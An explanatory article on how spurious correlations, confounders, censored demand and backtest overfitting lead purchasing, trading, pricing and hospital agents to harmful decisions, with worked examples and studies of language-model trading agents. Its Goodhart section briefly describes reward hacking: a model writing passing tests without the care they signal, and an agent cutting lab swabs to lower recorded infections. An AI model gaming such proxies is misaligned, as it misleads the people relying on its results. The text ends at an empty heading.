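# How spurious correlations lead automated purchasing and decision agents to harmful actions

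## Why a good prediction can be a bad reason to act

An automated decision agent is software that chooses actions and carries them out to reach a set goal. Some agents trade shares, reorder stock, set prices or steer treatment in hospitals. A newer kind runs on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and shops on the open web with a real payment card. Almost all of them depend on patterns in past data, but some patterns hold only as long as nobody acts on them. An agent that acts on such a pattern can spend a lot of money or withhold useful care for no benefit, even though its predictions were accurate the day before.

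The agent's *objective* is the quantity that its builders or users tell it to increase or reduce, such as infections on a ward or profit per order. Often what they want is hard to measure, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute such as a patient's past medical costs for medical need. The agent usually has to estimate how its actions affect the objective from *observational data* alone, meaning records of what happened under earlier decisions that nobody randomised. A *spurious correlation* is an association between two things in such records that does not come from one causing the other.

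Spurious correlations can be strong, although the word "spurious" suggests weakness. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A spurious correlation can also be stable and useful. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A model could therefore predict the tides fairly well from a light meter, but adding floodlights would not change the tides.

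Machine-learning researchers do not all use "spurious" in this causal sense. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, starts with the statistical meaning (an association that is coincidental or due to an outside variable) but bases its formal definition on attributes that do not predict the correct label. Bell and Wang, who began by closely reading 65 papers, found very few that relied on causal theory. Researchers mostly asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether it was socially or ethically harmful. Those standards may be good enough for software that only labels pictures, but the causal sense is the one that matters for an agent, because an agent changes the thing its data describe.

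### Where spurious correlations come from

The most familiar source of spurious correlation is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences two things and so makes them move together. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* describes a similar pattern in hotels, where managers raise prices when demand is high, so high prices and high sales occur in the same weeks. An agent that mistook this correlation for cause and effect would raise prices in a slow February week to try to fill rooms.

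A *selection effect* is an association that arises because somebody recorded, accepted or kept only some cases. Suppose a catalogue lists only products that are either cheap or well made. Among the listed products, the cheap ones will tend to be worse, even if price and quality are unrelated in the wider market, because the catalogue left out everything expensive and badly made. Statisticians call the listing a *collider* because two separate causes, cheapness and quality, both lead to it. Looking only at the listed products, which they call conditioning on the collider, creates a link between those causes. Sales records are similarly incomplete because they omit purchases customers would have made if the product had been in stock.

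Colliders can mislead careful analysts too. *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019) describes the "birthweight paradox": low-birthweight babies die less often if their mothers smoked. This happens because smoking is one of several causes of low birthweight, and some of the others are much deadlier. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small because of one of those deadlier causes. An automatic procedure that adjusts for every variable associated with the outcome will adjust for birthweight, and may make smoking appear to protect small babies when it does not.

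Two things can match for years by coincidence, with no mechanism linking them. In all sixteen US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the result of a particular Washington football game that year matched whether the incumbent party kept the White House, but in 2004 it did not. An agent that searches thousands of patterns and keeps those that fit best will find some like this by luck.

Finally, any two quantities that rise over the years will correlate because of this *shared trend*, as the prices of bandages and cinema tickets do during inflation.

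These sources need different remedies. New data tends to expose a coincidence, and a shared trend often disappears when the analyst compares year-to-year changes instead of levels. But no amount of data of the same kind will remove a confounder or a selection effect that the records do not reveal. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. As the Stanford economist Susan Athey told Chipman (2017) in *Fixing Big Data’s Blind Spot*, "Some problems simply aren't solvable with more data or more complex algorithms." Pearl (2009) goes further in *Causal inference in statistics*, arguing that no statistical method can detect or correct confounding on its own. Someone has to judge what causes what, and observational data cannot test that judgement.

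### Observing a value and setting it

Carnegie Mellon University's *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes, includes a story about a mother who notices that tall children read better than short ones. She stretches her small child on a device until he is tall, but his reading does not improve. Height does predict reading, because older children are taller and have had more schooling. The mother's mistake was to use that correlation to predict the effect of making a child taller.

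In the usual notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happened to take the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would occur if somebody set X to x across the whole population. Setting a variable instead of observing it is called an *intervention*. A predictive model ordinarily estimates the first quantity, but an agent that places an order needs the second.

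Nothing in the first quantity settles the second. Pearl's explanation is that a probability distribution describes the world under one set of conditions, and the laws of probability do not dictate how it would alter if someone changed those conditions. Take rain and wet lawns. "Rain wets lawns" and "wet lawns bring rain" can both reproduce the same table of joint frequencies exactly, and only background knowledge about the weather tells anyone which is true. (This association is not spurious in the strict sense, since rain really does cause wet lawns. An agent with a hose and orders to end a drought would fail all the same, because it would be setting the effect and waiting for the cause.)

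Plenty of decisions need no causal knowledge. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker who must decide in a drought whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the rain and π for the payoff. The gain from changing the decision has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

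The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct payoff of the decision at a given level of rain, and calculating it requires only a forecast of the rain, Y. The remaining product is the payoff from changing the rain, and it depends on the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the product is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its total payoff depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

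Many purchasing decisions involve both predicting an outcome and trying to change it. An agent that stocks antibiotics because it forecasts more infections next month is preparing for those infections, so it mainly needs an accurate forecast. If it buys a product to reduce infections, it also needs to know whether the product reduces them.

### The hospital dressing

In a hypothetical hospital, a purchasing agent is used to reduce wound infections. Some wards use an expensive dressing and others use the ordinary kind. Because of habit and budget, the expensive dressing has gone mostly to wards whose patients were already at low risk of infection.

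| Wards | Costly dressing? | Patients | Infections | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | Yes | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Low-risk | No | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| High-risk | Yes | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| High-risk | No | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All | Yes | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| All | No | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

The agent compares the bottom two rows. The infection rate is 3.6% for patients with the dressing and 8.4% for patients without it, a difference of 48 infections per 1,000 patients, so the agent buys the dressing for everyone. But within each kind of ward the dressing makes no difference, so the purchase prevents no infections. The hospital had 120 infections among its 2,000 patients before the purchase, and it has 120 again among the next 2,000 patients of the same mix.

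The two probabilities come from the same ward-level rates with different weights. Of the patients who had the dressing, 80% were on low-risk wards, so P(infection | dressing) = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the hospital puts the dressing on everybody, half the patients who get it are on low-risk wards and half are on high-risk wards, so P(infection | do(dressing)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The same calculation for the ordinary dressing also gives 6%. This reweighting is the standard adjustment for a confounder, and it gives the right answer only if ward risk is the only factor that influenced both who got the dressing and who got infected. If the hospital had not recorded ward risk, the agent would have had only the bottom two rows, and no analysis of them would have revealed the mistake.

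The 3.6% figure was fine as a prediction, and an insurer could have used it to forecast infections among dressed patients as long as dressings were still allocated in the old way. It would also have met most of the standards that Bell and Wang found machine-learning researchers using, because the dressing is relevant to infection, the pattern would have held in unseen records from the same hospital, and a busy human manager might well have made the same comparison.

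The first harm is wasted money. If the dressing costs $30 more per patient, extending it to the 1,000 patients who lacked it costs $30,000 and prevents no infections. The agent wrongly calculates that each infection avoided would cost $625, which would be a bargain.

Buying the dressing also harms patients, because the money could have gone to something that works. For example, a hand-washing programme at the same price might have cut the infection rate on high-risk wards from 10% to 8%. That would actually prevent 20 infections among 1,000 patients, but the agent ranks it below the dressing, which it predicts would prevent 48. If a vendor sells the same agent to a hundred such hospitals that also give the dressing mostly to low-risk wards, they waste $3 million in total, and 2,000 patients get infections that hand-washing would have prevented. Because the copies of the agent learn from similar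 records, they all err in the same direction, whereas a hundred human buyers might have made different mistakes, some of which would have cancelled out.

The agent's own monitoring may not correct the mistake. After the purchase, the infection rate among patients wearing the more expensive dressing rises from 3.6% to 6%. The agent could easily blame a bad batch and order an even more expensive brand. Nobody in the hospital now wears the ordinary dressing, so the agent can no longer make the comparison that might have revealed the mistake.

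### Accuracy once the agent starts to act

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's accuracy can hide the harm caused by acting on its predictions. Its example is hypothetical but rests on realistic medical assumptions. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, and decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping, and they die even sooner. The survival gap between the groups widens, and the model now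 separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.

The standard score for that kind of separation is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. In that setting, the AUC can rise after deployment because the model causes harm, as with the radiotherapy. It can also fall because the model helps, as when doctors start giving a useful drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack and fewer of them have one. The paper also proves that a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment was useless for the decision, because it changed nothing. Hospitals rarely start from treating everyone or no one, so these links between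 AUC and benefit may not hold in practice. The broader lesson, which *From algorithms to action* (2022) also reaches, does not depend on them. The gap between a model's accuracy and its value for decisions is causal, and larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not close it.

Results in practice are mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model into an institution is itself a policy intervention and should be judged by its results. They contrast two programmes for at-risk students. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects.

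The people most likely to suffer a bad outcome are not necessarily the people an action would help. Athey gives the example of firms that predict which customers are about to leave and send them discounts. At one firm that analysed the matter more rigorously, only 50% of the customers at high risk of leaving were also among those on whom the offer worked best. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) shows mathematically that, in a model built from yes-or-no variables, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it.

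Predicted outcomes can still be a good enough basis for choosing whom to act on. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) sets out when ranking people by predicted outcome works as well as ranking them by estimated effect, or better. Outcomes are often much easier to estimate than effects. If the two are even moderately correlated, and the agent only has to choose whom to act on first, ranking by outcome can work better. In retail, for instance, marketing often has its largest effect on customers who already spend the most. This seriously qualifies the case against acting on predictions, but somebody still has to check that outcomes and effects are correlated, which is itself a causal claim.

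Hernán and colleagues note that a prior hospital stay predicts death among heart-failure patients, yet nobody proposes refusing admission to save lives. An algorithm that plays Go never faces this problem, because the rules determine what follows from every move and the algorithm can play any number of games to learn the results. Purchasing, pricing and medicine have neither fully known rules nor unlimited trials. Human experts have made mistakes in such fields too. Hernán and colleagues recall that a generation of researchers and clinicians believed hormone therapy after menopause reduced heart disease, based on analyses that ignored basic causal considerations.

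### A test for telling this failure from others

One test is whether the association would still hold if the agent set the variable itself. For the dressing, it would not. The same test helps distinguish this failure from others that look similar on an invoice.

Suppose the hospital receives ten times as many dressings as it needs because a program misread "boxes" as "units". This is a software fault, and the remedy is to fix the code; the agent's estimate of what dressings do may be sound. Or suppose a language model justifies the order by citing a clinical trial that never took place. This is an invented fact, with no association to test, and anyone who looks for the trial will find that it doesn't exist. Looking things up would not have helped with the original dressing, since every number in that table is true.

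Manipulation requires another party with an interest in the agent's choice, such as a supplier who doctors the ward records or plants misleading text on a product page. The defence is to secure the evidence. No one tampered with anything in the dressing case, and perfectly secure records would have led to the same purchase. (The two failures can meet, of course. A seller who discovers that an agent pays for some irrelevant feature has every reason to supply it.)

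Harm from a correct model with a bad objective is easier to confuse with harm from a spurious correlation. If managers tell the agent to minimise spending on dressings, it may correctly predict that ordering none will bring spending to zero. This relationship is causal, so spending does fall to zero when the agent stops ordering, but infections rise sharply. A better causal estimate would not prevent this, because the agent did what its managers asked.

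A proxy that predicts a goal well can stop doing so once an agent optimises for it. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms behind the law. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is only loosely related to the goal, as height is to basketball ability. In *extremal* Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the relationship held. *Causal* Goodhart involves a spurious correlation, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as a non-causal link between proxy and goal, so that intervening on one may fail to affect the other. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the proxy.

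Software offers clear examples of features that predict quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers an automated judge of written answers that has learned to associate length with quality, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no better. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the proxy is the presence of tests in computer code. Careful programmers write both tests and correct programs, so tests predict correctness, but a language model told to add tests can write passing ones without the care that made tests a good sign.

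The people who choose an agent's objective can make the causal mistake themselves, so the test should cover their reasoning too. Suppose the hospital's agent must reduce *recorded* infections, and it does so by sending fewer swabs to the laboratory. Fewer swabs do cause fewer recorded infections, so the agent has made no causal mistake. The managers wrongly assumed that whatever lowered the recorded number would lower the real one. Fixing the problem requires changing the objective, because retraining the agent on more data would only make it better at avoiding swabs.

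Records can also misstate the size of an effect. A real dressing might prevent 5 infections per 1,000 patients when the records suggest 48, and it could still be worth buying at the right price. In the hotel example, even the direction is wrong, since prices and sales rise together although a higher price, all else equal, puts guests off. An agent needs to know how large the effect is when the agent sets the variable itself, and the most dependable way to learn that is to set the variable at random. If a coin flip had decided which patients got the costly dressing, each group would have had about the same share of high-risk patients, and the infection rate would have been roughly 6% in both.

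## Trading rules found by searching past data

A trading program is a simple purchasing agent: it buys or sells when prices or other data match some pattern. Financial firms were using computers to search for such patterns long before language models existed, so finance has a long record of what happens when people put money on a coincidence or a shared trend. (Some famous automated-trading losses came from software faults instead, and led to limits on orders.)

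### Why unrelated series correlate

In 1926 the British statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over that period. According to *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), Yule called this a "nonsense-correlation" and rejected even ingenious attempts to explain it by a real connection. He suspected that the correlation came from the kind of data used. Each year's figure is usually close to the previous year's, so the figures are not the independent random draws that ordinary statistical tests assume.

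Unrelated series can correlate even without a steady trend. Suppose two people each toss a coin every day and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. Each total moves only one step at a time, so it tends to stay high or low for long stretches. Over fifty days, the two totals can easily drift in the same direction or in opposite directions. The usual significance test treats the fifty days as fifty independent pieces of evidence, when they contain only a few.

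Statisticians call such a running total a *random walk*, and share prices behave much like one. Correlations between independent random walks are often large, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes. Their standard deviation is about 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 is very weak evidence of a real relationship. A longer record does not make these correlations smaller, because a random walk over 5,000 days looks much like one over 50 once both are scaled to the same size. More flexible methods may have the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that distance correlation, a measure that also picks up curved relationships, does not shrink to zero as the walks get longer.

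In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks on a computer and used regression, which fits one series to another, to look for a relationship between them. A test that should have given a false positive one time in twenty gave one about three times in four. They called these results *spurious regressions*. One warning sign is a close fit with errors that persist from one period to the next.

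Comparing changes instead of levels usually prevents spurious correlations between random walks, as it does between series with shared trends, but it can hide a real long-run relationship between the levels. Someone who searches through enough series can still find a match by chance.

In *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (1995), David Leinweber, a quantitative investor, describes searching a United Nations database covering 140 countries, as a joke, for data that fitted the yearly closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Butter production in Bangladesh accounted for 75% of the variation in the index. Adding American butter and cheese raised this to 95%, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 99%. Leinweber called the model useless outside the years he had fitted. He also drew a curve exactly through ten yearly closes, using only the date. Its forecast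 for the end of 1993 was minus 64,311, while the actual level, by his figures, was 445.

### How a search makes worthless rules look good

Traders usually try out a rule in a *backtest*, a simulation of what it would have earned in the past. They often summarize the result with the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns. A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its estimated annual ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y, where y is years of data.

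A single worthless rule has about a 1% chance of looking more than 2.3 standard errors better than zero. Among 100 independent worthless rules, one on average will do so. The expected score of the best of N such rules, in standard errors, is approximately

(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 rules this gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. With five years of data the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best rule should show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 with no skill at all. For comparison, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, reports 0.98 for simply holding an S&P 500 fund from 2017 to 2021.

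Much of the inflation in the best score comes from the first rules tested. Raising the number of rules from 100 to 10,000 only moves the best score from 2.5 to about 3.9 standard errors. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use the formula to show that ten worthless versions of a rule, tested on one year of data, can be expected to produce a best Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, 45 versions are enough to expect a best ratio of 1. They call selecting a rule this way *backtest overfitting*.

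They also searched for a monthly trading rule in about four years of daily prices generated as a random walk. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that would trigger a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination entered on the eleventh business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

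A trading rule overfitted to past data can lose money when used later. In simulations by Bailey and colleagues, the rule that looked best on past data went on to earn zero on average, before trading costs, when past returns did not affect later ones. When the series tended to return to a long-run level, the best-looking rules tended to lose money. Investors who believe an inflated backtest are also likely to borrow too much to trade on it.

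Nobody can judge a backtest without knowing how many others its author tried. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding that number to an old fraud. A forecaster writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the forecaster does the same with only those who got the correct forecast the month before. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

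### The optimizer's curse

When an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse, and it applies whether the agent is choosing trading rules or suppliers of bandages. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

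The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed an error in their simulation, the disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three standard errors apart.

Suppose a hospital's agent compares 30 suppliers, none of which would save any money. If its estimates of the savings have a standard error of $10,000, the best-looking supplier will appear to save about $20,000. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the supplier with the highest one may still be the best guess, but the agent will misjudge how much to pay and whether switching is worth the trouble. When some estimates are noisier than others, the agent is also more likely to choose badly, because the suppliers it knows least about are the most likely to have extreme estimates.

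Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before seeing the data, and moving noisier estimates further. If the true savings from suppliers typically vary by $5,000 around zero, and the estimate's error is typically $10,000, the new estimate should get a weight of 5,000² / (5,000² + 10,000²), or 0.2. The apparent $20,000 saving shrinks to $4,000. But someone has to estimate the $5,000 figure, and setting it too high leaves much of the overestimate in place.

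A company that runs hundreds of randomised experiments and adopts the winners is still selecting for luck, even though randomisation removes confounding from each experiment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies a shrinkage correction to the measured effects of such experiments.

### Remedies and how they fail

The simplest way to guard against spurious rules is to search for a rule in some years of data and test the best one in others. Leinweber recommends this but warns that each test on the reserved data makes them a little more a part of the search, and researchers cannot quickly replace them because the market has only one past. Bailey and colleagues add that such a test ignores how many rules the researcher tried. Someone who keeps testing new rules on the same reserved years will eventually find one that passes by chance.

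A short test is also weak evidence that a trading rule works. Gencay calculates that if a rule's true Sharpe ratio is 0.6, it takes about eleven years of fresh data for the measured ratio to be two standard errors above zero. In one of Gencay's tests, even a portfolio with random weights made 23% over the nine years of data held back for testing.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of trials grows. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* is roughly the level of confidence that a rule is better than the score luck alone should give the best of N trials. That score comes from the formula above, scaled by how much the trials' results vary.

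Gencay had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, propose 100 strategies for trading US shares, and recorded every test. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. With 102 trials, luck alone would be expected to produce a best ratio of about 1.21. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of trials, was 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, while holding all the shares in equal amounts earned 40.8%. The best strategy from a similar search with Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, lost 29% in the later period.

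This correction works only if every trial is counted. Gencay's software automatically counted the agent's own trials, but no such count includes earlier searches by other people, and a language model has probably read about the patterns they favoured. The correction also does not account for leaked information. When Gencay deliberately gave a rule the next day's returns, its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 and it passed with a deflated ratio of 1.00. A strict standard can also reject a strategy that has real skill. In five shorter repeats of the search, every winning strategy made money in the reserved years but none passed, so the test could not distinguish modest skill from luck.

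The remaining remedy is to state a causal reason and an exact rule before looking at any results. A single trial needs no correction for searching, so the standard of proof is lower, but the reason may still be wrong. Gencay tested a hypothesis of this kind, and the rule's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.34 in 2007–2016 to −0.15 in 2017–2025. Even when the reason is right, the rule can earn nothing because other traders have already acted on it.

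An explanation given after seeing the result is much weaker evidence for a trading rule than one given beforehand. Leinweber points out that a model based on interest rates, economic growth and housing starts could fit the data as well as one based on butter production and make no more sense, yet sound far more plausible. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any pattern in seconds.

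### Language-model trading agents

A language model's training data may also describe what happened during the years of the backtest. Suppose a share soared in 2021, and a model trained on news articles about the rise buys that share in a simulation of 2021. Its choice correlates with the return only because the return influenced the choice through those articles. In live trading, there are no articles reporting next month's prices, so this correlation disappears.

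*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. The study compared the agents' results on large technology-heavy US shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.8% and 13.4%. In the later period, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

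That drop does not prove that the agents had been relying on memory. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, caution that a later test period also brings different market conditions, and that two markets can rise by the same amount in very different ways. But Li and colleagues have other evidence of reliance on memory. Three language models averaged over 85% on 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading agents saw, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

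Published studies rarely rule out this problem. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies. In 16 of them, the model's memory could have affected the results, but none of the 16 fully documented what the model might already have learned. None of the 18 reported correcting for the number of configurations tried. The risk setting for FinMem, a well-known system, was chosen because it produced the highest return in the test period itself.

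Some newer tests try to limit what a model can recall. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a benchmark that hides the identities of shares and checks whether attackers can work them out. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small to mid-sized models on a rally in 2026, a falling market in 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020, with company names visible in some runs and hidden in others. The agents could see only headlines published before each decision.

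Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date made the rule appear to earn 0.32% per trade. But many of those headlines came out after the market had closed, so the simulation traded on news before it was published. With correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

Wang also asked one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to recall how shares had moved in 2022 without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for a period after its training, which could be due to chance. Yet in 91 runs, including those covering 2020 and 2022, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. Only a very large advantage would have been detectable in a single run, but this excess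 return averaged −2.3% a year across all runs, and the top of its margin of error was barely above zero. So a model that can recall past prices does not necessarily profit from them in a backtest, and how much recall affects the results of other studies remains uncertain.

The five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with good news, but the news score had almost no relation to returns over the following week (a rank correlation of 0.004). Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, or swapped them with headlines about other companies, and found no clear change in returns.

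The agents were much better at following instructions. When Wang told an agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of its money in stocks fell in all six paired runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. Wang concludes that builders should find a profitable rule themselves and use the agent to carry it out. With that approach, a coincidence is most likely to be mistaken for a real pattern during the builder's own backtest.

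## Ordering, pricing and advertising systems that learn from their own results

Ordering and pricing systems learn from data that their own past actions helped produce. A shop cannot sell more than it ordered, and a hotel only learns how guests respond to the prices it has charged. A system that treats such records as plain facts about customers can learn a pattern that it created itself. A small investor's trading program largely avoids this problem, because its trades barely affect the share prices it will study later.

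### Orders that shrink

Suppose demand for sandwiches at a shop alternates daily between 10 and 30, averaging 20 a day. The shop throws away unsold sandwiches at closing time. Its ordering agent starts by ordering 20 a day, and every few weeks it resets the daily order to the average daily sales since the last change.

On slow days the shop sells 10. On busy days it sells all 20, and another 10 customers leave with nothing. The till doesn't record those 10 people, so their demand is *censored*. Recorded sales average 15 a day, so the agent orders 15 next. The shop now sells only 15 on busy days, the average falls to 12.5, and the agent cuts the order again.

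| Daily order | Sales on slow days | Sales on busy days | Average recorded sales | Average true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 20 |
| 11.25 | 10 | 11.25 | 10.6 | 20 |
| Close to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

For any order q between 10 and 30, average sales are (10 + q)/2, so each revision halves the distance between the order and 10. The order ends up at the level of the slowest days, and the shop turns away half the people who want a sandwich.

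The agent's forecasts look better as this happens. At the start it orders 20 and sells 15 on average. By the end it orders 10, sells 10 every day and throws nothing away. A manager who checked forecast error and waste would conclude that the agent had learned to predict demand.

If a sandwich costs $1 and sells for $3, the shop makes $25 a day with an order of 20, but only $20 with an order of 10. The best order is 30, which makes $30. (If the sandwich sold for less than $2, an order of 10 really would be best, because each extra sandwich sells only every other day. But the agent would reach 10 in either case, since it never considers the profit on a sandwich.)

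Ignoring the days when the shop sold out, because their sales figures are incomplete, makes the problem worse. The remaining days are all slow ones, so the order drops to 10 immediately. Recording a sold-out day as "demand of at least 20" and estimating the rest statistically is better, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how far demand exceeds the order. Once the order is down to 11, a day when 12 people want sandwiches and a day when 30 do produce the same sales total. The time of the last sale would help distinguish them, if the shop recorded it.

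The surest way to find out is to order too many on purpose. If the shop ordered 35 on two successive days, it would sell 10 and then 30, and the agent would see the full range of demand. In this example, the shop would make $50 over the two days despite throwing away 30 sandwiches, compared with $40 at the smaller order.

If a system stops ordering an item, it gets no new sales data to show whether customers would buy it. A language-model agent running a café in Stockholm stopped ordering fresh food, but that alone does not show that the cause was censored demand, meaning demand that sales records miss because the item was unavailable.

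### The airline version

Airlines face a more complicated version of this problem because customers who cannot get one ticket may buy another. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how an airline that learns from its own sales can steadily lose revenue. A conference paper with the same title (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) sets out the model and works through an example.

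An airline sells seats on a flight at a full fare f₁ and a discount fare f₂. It must choose a *protection level*, the number of seats to hold back for full-fare passengers. Once only that many seats remain, it stops selling discount tickets. Say the fares are $100 and $70. Holding back one more seat is worthwhile if the chance of selling it at $100 is above 70%, since the airline could otherwise have had $70 for certain. The standard method, Littlewood's rule, therefore picks the protection level L at which

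P(full-fare demand > L) = f₂ / f₁

This works if the two kinds of customer are separate and the discount customers book first. Full-fare demand then doesn't depend on the protection level, and the airline can estimate it from past flights. But some customers are flexible and will pay the full fare only when no discount ticket is available. The number of full-fare tickets they buy depends on the protection level the airline chose.

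In the example, the plane has 100 seats. An average of 50 customers who will only buy discount tickets book first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who will only buy full-fare tickets. The airline wrongly believes there are 75 discount customers and 75 full-fare customers. The table shows what happens at several protection levels if exactly 50 customers of each type turn up.

| Seats held back | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
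|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | $9,100 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | $8,200 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $7,000 |

In every row, the airline sells exactly one full-fare ticket for each seat it held back, so its estimate of full-fare demand seems correct whatever level it chooses.

In the actual model, the number of customers varies randomly from flight to flight, and the best protection level is 95. The airline's mistaken beliefs lead it to choose 70, which loses some revenue. It loses more when it starts to learn. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that started with a protection level of 100 and updated it after each flight based on observed full-fare sales. In ten runs of up to 2,000 flights, the level fell to the worst possible value.

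As long as the discount seats sell out, full-fare sales cannot exceed the number of seats held back. The airline can therefore see evidence that it held back too many seats but not that it held back too few, so the level drifts down. The airline would earn more by keeping its first wrong estimate for ever than by revising it after every flight.

The sandwich shop could stop its orders from shrinking by counting the customers it turned away, but an airline may need to do more. A flexible customer who buys a discount ticket never asks for a full-fare one, so even a complete list of refused customers leaves that person out. Kleywegt and colleagues conclude that revenue can spiral down even if the airline's figures include the demand it could not serve. The airline has to model how customers choose between the tickets on offer, or deliberately vary the protection level and compare the results.

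These theorems and simulations describe a simplified airline, so they do not show how much money any real airline has lost. However, Kleywegt and colleagues note that some practitioners already knew of the effect and that other researchers had reproduced it in an earlier simulation.

### Prices and sales that rise together

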